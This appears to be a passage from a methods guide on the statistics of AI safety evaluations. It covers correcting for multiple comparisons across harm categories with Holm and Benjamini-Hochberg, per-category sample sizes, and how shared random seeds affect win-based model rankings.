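Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If safety training had no effect in any of nine harm categories, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of nine independent tests at the 5% level would show a significant change. Friedrich and colleagues compare 17 models by release date, and testing every pair of them would take 136 comparisons.

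Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one less, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a first search for categories to examine more closely. The tester should count every comparison, including those the report leaves out.

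Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine language models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although each of the three would have passed an ordinary 5% test on its own. He had to use unpaired tests because only the overall scores were public, and he expects paired tests would find more of the gaps significant.

Each category also has fewer prompts than the whole test. If the before-and-after example had nine equal categories, each would contain about 28 prompts, and the paired margin for one category would be about ±6 points. To pass the strictest step of Holm's method, the rate in a category would have to change by about 9 points. A tester who wants a verdict on each category therefore needs many more prompts or a hierarchical model with partial pooling.

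When ranking several models, the tester should compare unsafe rates instead of counting how often one model beats another. Sharing seeds doesn't change the expected difference between two rates. But Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it can change a ranking based on wins, even with unlimited samples. In their experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with separate random draws, but the original came first alone with shared draws. Similar models tie more often when they share draws, which lowers their win rates against each other without making either model worse.
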